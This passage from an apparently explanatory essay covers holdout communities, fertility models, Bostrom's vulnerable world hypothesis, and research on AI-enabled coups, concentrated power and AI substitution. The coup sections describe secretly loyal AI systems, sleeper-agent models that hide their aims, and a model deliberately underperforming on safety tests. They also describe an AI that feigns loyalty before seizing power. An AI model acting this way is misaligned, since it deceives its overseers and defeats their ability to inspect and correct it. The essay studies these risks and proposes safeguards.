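| 90% | 59% | 12% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

The result depends heavily on both numbers, and nobody has measured either for any AI technology. What counts as a group is also unclear. There are about 200 countries and thousands of religious communities, but if 20 groups follow the fashions of three dominant cultures, they make only three independent choices. The chance that everyone adopts is then 0.9^3, or about 73 per cent.

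A common cause also makes unanimity much more likely. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an event that makes every group adopt the practice, for instance because one company's AI becomes part of every phone and payment system. If the event does not happen, the groups choose independently as before. The probability that all 20 adopt is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 39 per cent, up from 12 per cent. Part of this increase occurs because the common cause raises each group's own risk from 90 to 93 per cent. If the independent risk is lowered to keep each group's total risk at 90 per cent, the probability that all 20 adopt is still about 33 per cent. Adding more groups lowers this probability, but never below the 30 per cent chance of the common cause.

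The calculation for independent groups suits the Fermi paradox better than it suits human societies, because groups on Earth constantly copy one another's entertainment, which civilisations on different planets could hardly do. Hanson makes the same observation about fertility. Nations used to have distinct cultures that resisted outside influence, but these converged over recent centuries, and birth rates fell nearly everywhere. He thinks that only a few groups have isolated themselves enough to avoid this. If he is right, there are far fewer independent groups than countries, though one may be enough to avoid collapse.

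A group that abstains may still not survive the decline of the others. If each abstaining group has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that a given group both abstains and survives is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. The probability that none of the 20 groups does both is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, three times the original figure. If the chance of survival is 20 per cent, the probability that nobody is left rises to 67 per cent. The conditions holdout groups live in therefore affect the outcome as much as the number of groups does.

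### How long regrowth would take

A holdout group of 400,000 people, roughly the size of the Amish population, would reach 8 billion in about 286 years if it doubled every 20 years. That is 20,000-fold growth, or log₂(20,000) ≈ 14.3 doublings. Starting size matters little, since a group of only 4,000 people would need about 133 years more.

The growth rate matters far more. If a generation lasts 25 years, a population that doubles every 20 years has to grow about 2.4-fold each generation. A group that keeps 85 per cent of its children can do this if women have 5.6 surviving children on average. If they have only three, the group doubles about every 71 years and takes about a thousand years to reach 8 billion, instead of 286.

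Meanwhile, the majority would shrink gradually. Suppose it starts at 8 billion and halves every 50 years, which happens if each generation is about 30 per cent smaller than its parents'. After a century, the majority numbers 2 billion and the holdouts about 13 million. The two populations become equal after about 204 years, at roughly 470 million each. A slow decline gives the holdouts time to learn trades that outsiders used to do for them, but it also leaves them a minority for at least two centuries, and a much larger society could tax, absorb or ban them during that time.

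Steady doubling is a strong assumption. A commenter on *Bow To Our Future Overlords* objected that the United States could not support 300 million Amish in small farming communities. Either land would become too expensive for large families, or people would move to cities, encounter mainstream culture and have fewer children. The majority's decline would free some land, though, and many Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) already raise large families in cities. Still, the growth rate of a small rural group is poor evidence of how fast it would grow once it made up a third of the country.

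### Whether the children stay

The United Nations projects level or falling populations in countries that have moved to small families. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) disputes the assumption behind those projections. If children of large families tend to have large families themselves, they form a growing share of each generation, and average fertility rises again. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* suggests that cultures that succeed in pressing their members to have children could grow in a similar way, but describes the paper as short of proof. Even with a high birth rate, such a culture would not grow if too many of its children left.

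Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) show in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that this reasoning must also account for daughters who leave the group. In their model, a woman in the high-fertility group has F daughters on average, and a share r of them stay in the group's way of life. If nobody joins from outside, the group's size after t generations is its original size multiplied by (r × F)^t, so it grows only if r × F is greater than 1. With 1.2 daughters per woman and 80 per cent of them staying, the product is 0.96, and the group shrinks by 4 per cent per generation even though its women have more than enough children to replace themselves.

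Converts to a high-fertility way of life can slow population decline without stopping it. In a fuller example by Arenberg and colleagues, low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility way of life. The total population still shrinks, eventually by about 1 per cent per generation. To avoid shrinking in this model, a group must keep at least 1/F of its children, where F is the average number of daughters per woman. A group with 1.2 daughters per woman must therefore keep 83 per cent, but one with three can lose almost two thirds and still grow.

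Very large families are therefore a buffer against losses, but they are becoming rarer. Arenberg and colleagues used survey data from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births, and found falling fertility in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and fertility fell in every group. Geruso and Spears (2023) likewise report falling fertility in the few places where it is still high. They calculate that if the whole world had the US rate of 1.66 children per woman, there would be about 30 billion future people, compared with the roughly 50 quadrillion MacAskill has in mind.

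Both problems affected Kaufmann's predictions. Average family size fell by about 20 per cent between American women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among both the religious and the non-religious. The share of Americans describing themselves as religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. Kaufmann also cited a projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, which assumed growth of 30 per cent per decade. The church reported that membership grew from 14.1 million in 2010 to 16.7 million in 2020, an increase of about 18 per cent, and that the number of children added each year fell. The clearest exceptions among the groups in his book were the Haredim and the Amish, along with groups closely related to the Amish.

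Because of these exceptions, the evidence counts more heavily against Kaufmann than against Hanson. Indian villagers and American churchgoers watch the same films and attend many of the same schools as their neighbours, so it is not surprising that their families shrank too. Hanson's prediction covers only groups that deliberately isolate themselves, and he expects some of those to assimilate as well. For his prediction to come true, only one group has to keep its birth rate high and its children in the group for several centuries. Statistics from the past 50 years cannot settle whether any group will.

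### When abstaining gives no protection

Collapse does not need nearly everyone to take the same harmful path if the harm also reaches people who abstained. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom suggests that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

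That condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes. No institution can reliably solve problems that require cooperation between all states. And people's motives vary widely; many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over ten years. A disaster at this threshold might fall short of collapse, since a society can lose many people and still keep its courts and power stations running. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

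His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but physicists elsewhere would discover it. Banning the materials would be almost impossible, because civilisation depends on metal and people would still have hidden glass and batteries. Most people would never build a bomb, but some would, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened, and hundreds of cities might be destroyed.

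Having more independent groups makes it more likely that at least one escapes harm when each group can harm only itself, but it increases the danger when a single group can harm everyone. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 90 per cent chance of deciding against a project that would endanger everyone. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them decide against it is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, so there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead.

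Bostrom's other cases differ in how many people have to act.

| Practice or technology | How many must take part | Does abstaining protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive entertainment, small families | Nearly all groups | Largely |
| Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Hundreds of people, each destroying a city | No |
| A pathogen that one small team could make and that kills billions | One team | No |
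| Weapons that make it safe to strike first | One of a few powerful states | No |
| Global warming several times worse than the real one | A great many people, though not all | No |
| A physics experiment with a hidden flaw that destroys the planet | One laboratory | No |

The warming case shows that spill-over harm can also come from many people who each add very little. As Bostrom says, there would be no problem if only a small fraction of people drove cars or cut down trees. Yet a farmer who has never owned a car can still lose the harvest to drought. The number of people needed to cause damage is therefore a separate question from who suffers it. The universal-adoption argument depends on who suffers, but its supporters mostly discuss how many people it takes to cause the damage.

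Transformative AI could cause both self-contained and spill-over harm, so a community that abstained from it would still be exposed to some dangers, such as a war that began because one country feared a rival's AI. Bostrom gives historical examples of whole societies destroyed by inventions from elsewhere that they had not adopted, including indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania after Europeans learnt to cross oceans and project military force.

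When the harm from a technology spreads beyond the people who use it, avoiding collapse requires nearly everyone's cooperation. A community can give up addictive entertainment on its own, but it cannot end the danger from easily made weapons unless others give them up too. Bostrom considers it unrealistic to stop all technological development, because inventors almost everywhere would have to stop working, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Limits on particular technologies are more practical, such as his example of letting only a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA. He thinks general protection against inventions that let anyone cause mass destruction would require constant surveillance everywhere, which would give enormous power to whoever ran it.

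### Dependence on the majority

Even when a path directly harms only the people who take it, holdout groups can suffer because they trade with the people who are declining. A farming community that makes its own furniture may still buy steel, glass and medicine from outside and sell its crops to people in towns. It may also rely on a government whose soldiers and courts protect it. Losing that protection would be especially hard for pacifist groups like the Amish, who would have to find a way to defend their land without fighting or give up one of their central beliefs.

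Hanson acknowledges that such groups would face obstacles in running an entire economy and defending themselves, but argues that they are still better placed than any competitor he can identify because they already limit themselves to small-scale technology. A slow decline also helps. A community could learn to reuse scrap and run small forges if steel mills closed over a century. It would have no time to adapt if the payment system and the ports failed in one month, and hungry people from the cities might arrive before the next harvest. The argument is therefore much stronger for falling birth rates than for sudden failures, and an economy in which AI runs most essential services could fail suddenly.

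The majority can also harm a holdout group on purpose. Hanson warns that a declining but still powerful civilisation could force growing religious minorities to adopt more of its culture, which might bring their birth rates down to the general level. A state might, for example, close their schools because it objects to how they educate girls. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, a critical post on the blog Jabberwocking, claims that such groups achieve high fertility by keeping women at home and poorly educated. Whether or not this is the whole explanation, many voters would see this treatment of women as a good reason to intervene. Hanson wants the majority to leave these groups alone because he thinks interference would raise the risk of human extinction, but the groups cannot force it to.

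### Generations and machines

Natural selection and differences in family size take generations to change a population, and AI is changing much faster than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. In ten years, a community of 400,000 that doubles every 20 years would grow by 41 per cent to about 566,000, far too few people to change the course of events outside it.

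A defender of the argument can answer that speed doesn't matter as long as the harm stays with the adopters. If city dwellers stopped having children within a decade, a farming community could wait until the cities emptied and then move in, since it gains nothing from growing quickly. But this answer assumes that the adopters' land and wealth become available once their numbers fall, which need not happen if machines do the work. An automated economy could keep using land, water and energy when few people were left to benefit from it, and the farmers would still have to compete with it for those resources.

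Hanson forecasts economic decline "unless we achieve full AGI or end aging" before the population falls, and elsewhere he calls human-level AI an "off chance". In his account, innovation slows because there are fewer people to invent things, so it would not slow if machines could do the inventing. The economy could then keep growing as the population shrank, and refusing technology would again be a handicap. His forecast therefore doesn't support the prediction that the Amish will outlast transformative AI.

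### What a surviving group would rebuild

According to *Book Review*, MacAskill argues that Greenland would remain habitable in the worst plausible climate scenarios and that New Zealand might escape both a nuclear war and a pandemic. He also thinks survivors could probably rebuild after a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people. They would have seeds from modern crops and would know that farming was possible, even if no skilled farmers were left.

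One of MacAskill's examples of recovery is Hiroshima, where electricity returned to some districts within a day of the atomic bomb and to 30 per cent of homes within two weeks. But the rest of Japan could still send engineers, cable and food, and survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such help. They would also have less coal to work with than the first industrial society, because people have since used up most of the coal that is easy to reach. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled the production of iron and more engines. Charcoal can replace coal for some purposes, as it does in Brazilian steelmaking, but MacAskill is unsure whether a society could develop efficient engines with charcoal alone. He thinks the remaining coal near the surface might be enough for one more attempt at industrialising.

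A holdout group may not want to make that attempt. Hanson expects the world's future rulers to reject democracy, tolerance and much existing technology, and he compares them with medieval monks, who copied some Roman manuscripts and threw others away. He therefore suggests that people today separate useful knowledge from the values such groups would dislike, and simplify it so that those groups can try it in small steps. Economists, for example, could explain how to achieve social goals in general without assuming the goals of modern societies. He advises against hiding democratic ideas in practical manuals because he expects readers to notice.

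Miller imagined that the people who resisted the Great Temptation would go on to build spacecraft and meet others like themselves. The groups Hanson has in mind resist by avoiding outsiders and any technology that brings them into contact. Power grids, research laboratories and vaccine factories require thousands of specialists to work with strangers and train outside their home communities, which these groups avoid. They could fill the Earth in three centuries without restoring most of the lost institutions and knowledge. To rebuild them, many of their descendants would first have to give up the isolation that had let the group survive.

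## How advanced AI could let a small group rule

Bostrom thinks that general protection against easily made weapons would require constant surveillance, which would give enormous power to whoever ran it. But until now, nobody has been able to run a state alone. Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist about it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check on rulers. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

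### How many people can refuse

Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 people to carry out an illegal order, and the order fails if any of them refuses. If each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. If machines take over most of the work and the ruler needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

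Soldiers watch one another before they commit, so their decisions are not independent. Coups often succeed because the plotters make success look inevitable. If a false broadcast has a 30 per cent chance of convincing all 1,000 people that the fighting is over, the chance that they all comply is at least 30 per cent. Influence can also work against the ruler, since a colonel who would never refuse an order alone may do so once two others have.

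The calculation also assumes that the ruler needs all 1,000 people. On average ten of them refuse, so a ruler who could manage with any 980 would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Some coups have needed only a few battalions, when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Refusals therefore protect a country only when the people who refuse are hard to replace, and AI could make replacing them easy.

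Copies of an AI model are also less independent than people. A thousand copies that receive the same order will tend to make the same decision, so if the model has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the order has roughly a 99 per cent chance of being carried out. If its developers have trained it to refuse such orders reliably, all the copies should refuse. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who decides how the model behaves.

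### Three risk factors

An April 2025 Forethought report by Davidson and his co-authors considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No such system existed when the report came out. If AI comes to use computation as efficiently as the human brain, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock. The report cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. These figures are rough, but a much smaller workforce of this kind could replace an army or a civil service.

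One risk factor is that AI systems in powerful institutions could be openly loyal to the people at the top. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots' developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. The priority is hard to settle partly because leaders have legitimate authority. If a president orders robots to clear the parliament building, and the justice minister calls the order lawful while a court calls it unlawful, the robots have to follow one interpretation or the other.

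A second risk factor is secret loyalty, in which an AI system is built to serve one person or group while appearing, like a spy, to work for the institution that bought it. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced the research staff with obedient AI systems. He could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Eventually, an army could buy weapons controlled by one of these systems. Unlike an agency that discovers one human spy among its staff, an agency that runs on copies of one compromised model may have nobody else it can trust.

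Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they can act on them. This shows that hidden aims are possible, but not that they could get past a serious inspection. A Forethought paper describes the deception that developers could train into AI in 2025 as basic and easy to discover, and such training took a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The paper predicts that both obstacles will weaken as AI becomes more sophisticated and takes over AI research, though detection methods will improve as well. Detection will therefore depend largely on whether inspectors have AI as capable as the company's own and full access to the model and its training data.

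The last risk factor is exclusive access to capabilities that would help someone seize power. Rising costs may leave only a few developers at the frontier, and a government might merge them into a single project for security reasons. Inside a project, executives could demand access to unrestricted models, and fewer other people would need access as AI replaced researchers. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month delay would equal five years of progress at the old rate.

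Each of these risk factors makes the others worse. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could use them to install secret loyalties that nobody else could find. A secretly loyal model could give poor advice to its owner's opponents, or deliberately do badly in safety tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

### Who could seize power, and how

Davidson and his co-authors are most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. The table summarises their main routes to power.

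| Route | Who could take it | What it requires | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering military AI to stage a coup | A head of state or senior officer | Robots that replace soldiers and obey one person | Divide command, or require several approvals |
| Activating secret loyalties in military AI | Most likely the head of an AI company | Hidden loyalties that survive the army's tests | Audits, and several independent suppliers |
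| Hacking military AI | Anyone with far better hacking capabilities than others | Autonomous weapons that share the same flaws | Use the best hacking tools for defence first |
| Building a private force | A company head, or an official who abuses procurement | Automated weapons design and manufacture | Government oversight of weapons research and convertible factories |
| Removing checks from inside the government | An elected head of state | Loyal AI officials, or much better political advice than opponents have | Ban partisan use and share strategic capabilities widely |

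Building a private force is the only military route to power that does not depend on the state's army adopting robots. In Forethought's illustration, a company automates its research and then its factories, and raises trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has his robots build an army of tiny drones to disable key officials. Today such a project would need thousands of workers, many of whom might reveal it. Automation would remove the need for those workers, but the company would still have to hide its materials and factories from governments with advanced AI of their own.

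An elected leader could seize power with much less new technology. In another scenario, a head of state takes control of AI development and uses his private access to the AI to win landslide elections and choose which opponents to prosecute. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can effectively oppose him. Officers could also use AI in an ordinary military coup. They could hack an AI adviser that most of the army relies on and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded.

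Like all detailed scenarios, each of these is less likely because every step has to happen. But there are several routes, and blocking one leaves the others open. For example, a country that never bought combat robots could still lose its democracy to a leader with loyal AI officials. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability in the main text.

### Proposed safeguards

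Most proposed safeguards bring back people who can refuse orders. An army could keep its chain of command, with each junior officer controlling a small group of robots that a general can command only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large force could require approval from several people before it acts. If five officials must approve and each would independently refuse an illegal order half the time, all five would approve it only about 3 per cent of the time. A few such officials are a better check than 20 who almost always obey.

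Developers could also train models to obey the law and to refuse requests to install secret loyalties or get around security. To guard against tampering, they could split the stages of training between teams and compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model. Several outside parties could keep the fingerprint and use it to check later that nobody has changed the model. Forethought suggests more tentatively that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens and should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

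A rule that AI must obey the law still leaves open who interprets the law. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writers gain too much power. If they defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they interpret the text themselves, an unforeseen loophole might permit a coup. People accept court rulings partly because they could ignore a court that announced it was taking over the government, and Davidson and his co-authors doubt that AI should defer completely to any institution. Their most confident recommendation is to test models on a huge number of strange and contested cases before anything depends on how the models respond.

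A leader who wants to seize power might remove these protections. Davidson and his co-authors reply that some, such as the terms of a contract with an AI supplier, would be hard for one person to remove, and that many leaders would only try to seize power if an easy opportunity arose. They add that even powerful people have an interest in strong safeguards while they do not know who will be able to stage a coup. This last argument weakens over time, because the people leading AI development will increasingly know that they are ahead.

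### Losing influence without a coup

Rule by a few could also develop without anyone seizing power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) begins with office jobs. A company first hires fewer junior employees because AI does their work more cheaply. After a recession or a bad quarter it dismisses the remaining juniors, and later it cuts managers from the bottom up until only the top executives are left. An employer who wanted to keep its staff would struggle to compete, because rivals who automated would have lower costs. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, trade unions and cautious managers could slow this, and that robots for physical work seem further away.

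Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for how the incentives of states and companies change once AI produces most of the income. A government that depends on taxes from wages gains when people are healthy, educated and employed. Once most income comes from AI, the government can grow rich without them, so it has less reason to pay for their schools and hospitals. Drago and Laine compare this with states that depend on oil or minerals and neglect their citizens, though not every resource-rich state does. The process resembles gradual disempowerment, but here the influence passes to the people who own or control the AI.

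In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar loss of mutual dependence. Following earlier research, he argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes, which would have stopped their factories. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, a steward to manage the estate and a blacksmith to make tools, and custom obliged him to give them something in return. An owner with capable robots would need none of these people. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but catastrophic enough to deserve attention.

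He gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays wages and buys food and clothes, and the state can tax all of these transactions. If the family used the factory to make robots for itself instead, the robots could grow its food, make its clothes and look after the house, with no sale or wage to tax. The state would lose revenue just as unemployed people needed more help.

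Many people expect governments to solve this problem with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Carvalho objects that this assumes democratic institutions would survive the concentration of the economy. Pensioners are a useful test of his argument because they do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. This shows that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But most pensioners once paid taxes and have working relatives who want the system to continue. Their votes also count only because officials and soldiers respect election results. If machines did those jobs, a country would depend much more on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

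Drago and Laine also expect full automation to freeze people's relative wealth and status. Today a rich investor who wants a new medicine has to find a gifted chemist and persuade her to work on it. This gives talented people without money a way to gain wealth and influence. If AI did research better than any chemist, the investor could run as many copies of it as he could afford, and a poor but brilliant person would no longer have a scarce skill to sell. The people who owned the data centres and factories when automation arrived would keep their advantage.

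This freeze need not make anyone poor, since a generous basic income could let people without any influence live comfortably. It might be less complete than Drago and Laine fear. Owners could still make bad investments or quarrel over an inheritance, and a government that kept its power to tax could redistribute their property. If thousands of wealthy families owned the machines, society would be very unequal, but a very small group would not yet control it.

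Carvalho describes how the remaining power could become concentrated. Governments that want growth and fear falling behind China might exempt leading AI companies from ordinary regulation, finance them and bring them into the security services. Those companies could then buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses. A customer that had dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI could not easily go back, so its AI supplier could raise the price and take most of the profit. An AI company could even cut off a whole country, which Carvalho likens to a national strike, though one in which owners rather than workers withdraw labour.

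### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. They call this space the "narrow corridor". It lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates society, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state.) They argue that the state and society must keep growing stronger together, because if one stops, the other will dominate.

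*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to individual countries, using language models to score the power of the state and of society over time. The United Kingdom stays inside the corridor, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 move into state dominance. The Democratic Republic of the Congo stays weak on both measures, at about 3.2 each, while Colombia scores about 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society. These results mostly match Acemoglu and Robinson's classification, but the models' training data probably included material about the theory. The paper also places Mobutu's regime in Congo before the collapse around independence in 1960, although he took full power only in 1965. The scores are therefore more useful as illustrations of the theory than as independent evidence for it.

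Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AGI could push countries out of the narrow corridor between despotism and a state too weak to govern. They cite research suggesting that manufacturing jobs helped bring about democracy, because large industrial workforces were easier to mobilise and harder to suppress. If machines replaced those workers, the public would lose this source of power.

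Advanced AI could help a small group rule by making laws easier to enforce. Laws often rely on police officers to overlook harmless offences, and governments rarely have the staff to punish every breach. Tesla's self-driving software, for example, once let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had the company recall the software for this, though police officers rarely stop human drivers who do the same. AI that analysed every camera feed could apply the same strictness to everyone. An authoritarian ruler might find selective enforcement more useful. If almost everyone breaks some minor law, a government that sees every offence can almost always find a legal reason to arrest an opponent.

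AI could also weaken the state if people outside government used it more effectively than the government did. States can regulate only what they can see and measure, a condition the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to help people hide money in complicated financial structures or act through fake identities. Billions of AI agents might also do more business than officials could track. According to *AI and Leviathan Part III*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Hammond works, slow-moving governments would by default break up or shrink to a few core tasks.

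A failing state of this kind is closer to collapse than to concentrated rule, but a company with a private force can more easily replace a government that can no longer police its streets or pay its officials. Despotism doesn't guarantee rule by a very small group, since a surveillance state may still need the cooperation of millions of employees. It becomes concentrated rule only if AI replaces most of them.

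### Why such rule might last

Dictatorships often end when a ruler dies without an accepted successor, when his allies turn on him, or when he loses a war or faces an uprising. In his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan examined whether a totalitarian state could escape this pattern. He pointed out that the Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not share their zeal. People could also see from freer and richer countries that they could live differently. Caplan therefore worried about technology that might extend a ruler's life or make dissent easier to detect, and most of all about a world government with no outside rivals.

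AI could solve the succession problem even if rulers remained mortal, because a properly maintained AI need not abandon a dictator's goals as a human heir might. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems could store a set of goals digitally and keep pursuing them after the people who chose them had died. The system could keep copies in many places, compare them to find any that had changed, and restore those from an intact version.

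Allies and citizens would also have less power to end the regime. A conventional dictator has to reward his generals, who may one day prefer someone else. Forethought thinks a coup leader could replace even his closest supporters with AI, and that machines could keep the economy running through any strike. Monitoring would also require less human labour. The blog essay *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* points out that the East German secret police could not watch every citizen at once, because human informants and analysts could only cover a limited number of people. AI could read and listen to everything, and might identify organisers before they had met.

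A regime would be less likely to face rivals abroad if its country were far ahead in AI. Researchers at Forethought think very fast progress might let the leading country dominate all the others, so whoever seized power there could end up controlling the world. But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any country that makes a bid for AI supremacy, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, a regime could use AI to entrench itself at home and still have to compete abroad.

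AI could remove the usual causes of a regime's fall, but that does not mean the regime would last for centuries. A flaw shared by all copies of its AI could disable the police and the power grid on the same day. The AI would also eventually face situations that nobody had foreseen when the founders wrote its instructions. An order to "preserve the nation", for example, is unclear about what to do if half the country wants to secede. An AI that interpreted such orders for two hundred years might enforce something the founders never wanted.

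Such a regime could also last without everyone adopting its technology. People who had refused AI would still live under its rulers, so the regime would harm them too. Even a farming community that the rulers left alone could not wait for the regime to decline, though it might outlast a society that had too few children.

### Objections and replies

Some people doubt that any group would get far enough ahead to rule alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a possible future in which AGI changes little at first, because competitors soon catch up and governments cope. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this view some support in January 2025, when it released an open model, R1, that matched the leading American models at lower cost. Carvalho concluded that cheap AGI had become more likely. If small organisations could run it on their own computers, no company could threaten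 a country by cutting off its supply, and a leader with a clever AI strategist would face opponents who had one too.

Carvalho still expects some concentration, because the largest profits may go to companies that build services on cheap models, as Google and Amazon did on the internet. Even if everyone had access to the same model, a government that can run ten million copies would have a large advantage over an opposition party that can afford a thousand. Developers are also least likely to release the most dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design.

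Diffusion would also do little to reverse the intelligence curse. Carvalho argues that mutual dependence would be lost however many companies sold AI. Fifty rival firms and governments with robot workers might stop one another from staging a coup, but none of them would need ordinary people's labour. Access to AI would protect those people only if it gave them some bargaining power of their own, which is why Drago and Laine want AI that makes workers more capable and that individual users control.

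Forethought accepts that rulers might also lose control to AI systems they depended on but could not understand. An AI that only pretended to share a coup leader's aims might help him seize power and later take power itself. Lasting rule by humans would therefore require AI that reliably did what the rulers wanted. Progress on alignment could make such rule more secure unless the AI also served wider interests.

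The danger of losing control of the AI systems might deter a careful leader from staging a coup, but only if he noticed it. Few people would attempt a coup with systems that openly disobeyed them, but deceptive systems would appear loyal until no one could stop them. An ambitious general might also accept the risk because he feared that a rival would move first. If the coup ended in rule by AI, everyone else would be little better off, if at all, than under a human dictator.

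The safety objection is harder to answer, because giving everybody the best models would be reckless if one small team could use them to make a pathogen that killed billions. Putting development under a single authority might prevent such misuse, slow the race between companies and protect the models from theft. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge these benefits, but warn that a single project would have no equally capable outsiders to inspect it, and that any hidden loyalty in its systems could reach the whole government and army. Barak faced the same tradeoff over restricting access to powerful models.

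One proposal is to restrict dangerous AI capabilities to several parties that can watch one another. Weapons design would stay secret from the public, but more than one branch of government would oversee it. The people who defend critical systems would get hacking tools first. Everyone could use AI for political strategy, since an advantage there helps a would-be ruler more than a terrorist. For other dangerous work, auditors and legislators from different parties could see the records even if they could not use the models.

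Sharing control of the technology depends on the parties remaining independent. A president whose allies run the legislature, the courts and the audit office could satisfy every formal requirement and still control the technology alone. Sharing also increases the number of people who might leak or steal a dangerous model. If a single leak could kill billions, a government may decide to keep control in fewer hands and accept a greater risk of despotism. It would probably have to decide before anyone could measure either danger.

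## Models of competition between groups that rely on AI and groups that limit it

Some communities will use advanced AI more than others, whoever controls it. In 2026, several researchers published formal models of how heavy use affects a group's skills and knowledge, and one team modelled whether groups that use AI sparingly can outlast the rest. The models show which assumptions lead to decline or survival, but nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

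### AI as a complement or a substitute

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using generative AI. Someone who uses it as a complement asks for suggestions but still does the work, like a student who gets an outline from a chatbot and writes the essay herself. Someone who uses it as a substitute lets the AI do most of the work. Both uses improve the average result and make people's results more alike, and substitution has the larger effect on each.

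Variety matters because it helps skills accumulate. The model extends a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in the group. Most learners fall short of the teacher, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the best of them teaches the next generation. If all the learners get nearly the same result, hardly anyone surpasses the teacher.

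A learner's new skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the best of several attempts. Its peak lies at z − α, where z is the teacher's skill and α is the typical learning error, and β sets the spread. In a group of N people who all learn in the same way, the best learner surpasses the old teacher by about

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

In the main simulation, α is 1, β is 0.5 and N is 1,000. Using AI as a complement cuts the error by 20 per cent and the spread by 5 per cent, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half. If the teacher has a skill of 10, these values give the following results.

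| How the group uses AI | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9.29 | 12.74 |
| As a complement | 9.47 | 12.76 |
| As a substitute | 9.64 | 11.37 |

In the model, substitution spreads from person to person because substitute users are, on average, more skilled than complement users. People compare themselves with someone chosen at random and tend to copy that person's use of AI if he or she is more skilled. The average skill gap between the two groups is 0.17, and at that gap the less skilled person has about an 85 per cent chance of copying the other. If anyone can copy anyone, substitution is the only strategy that survives. Changing the learning parameters affects only how fast this happens.

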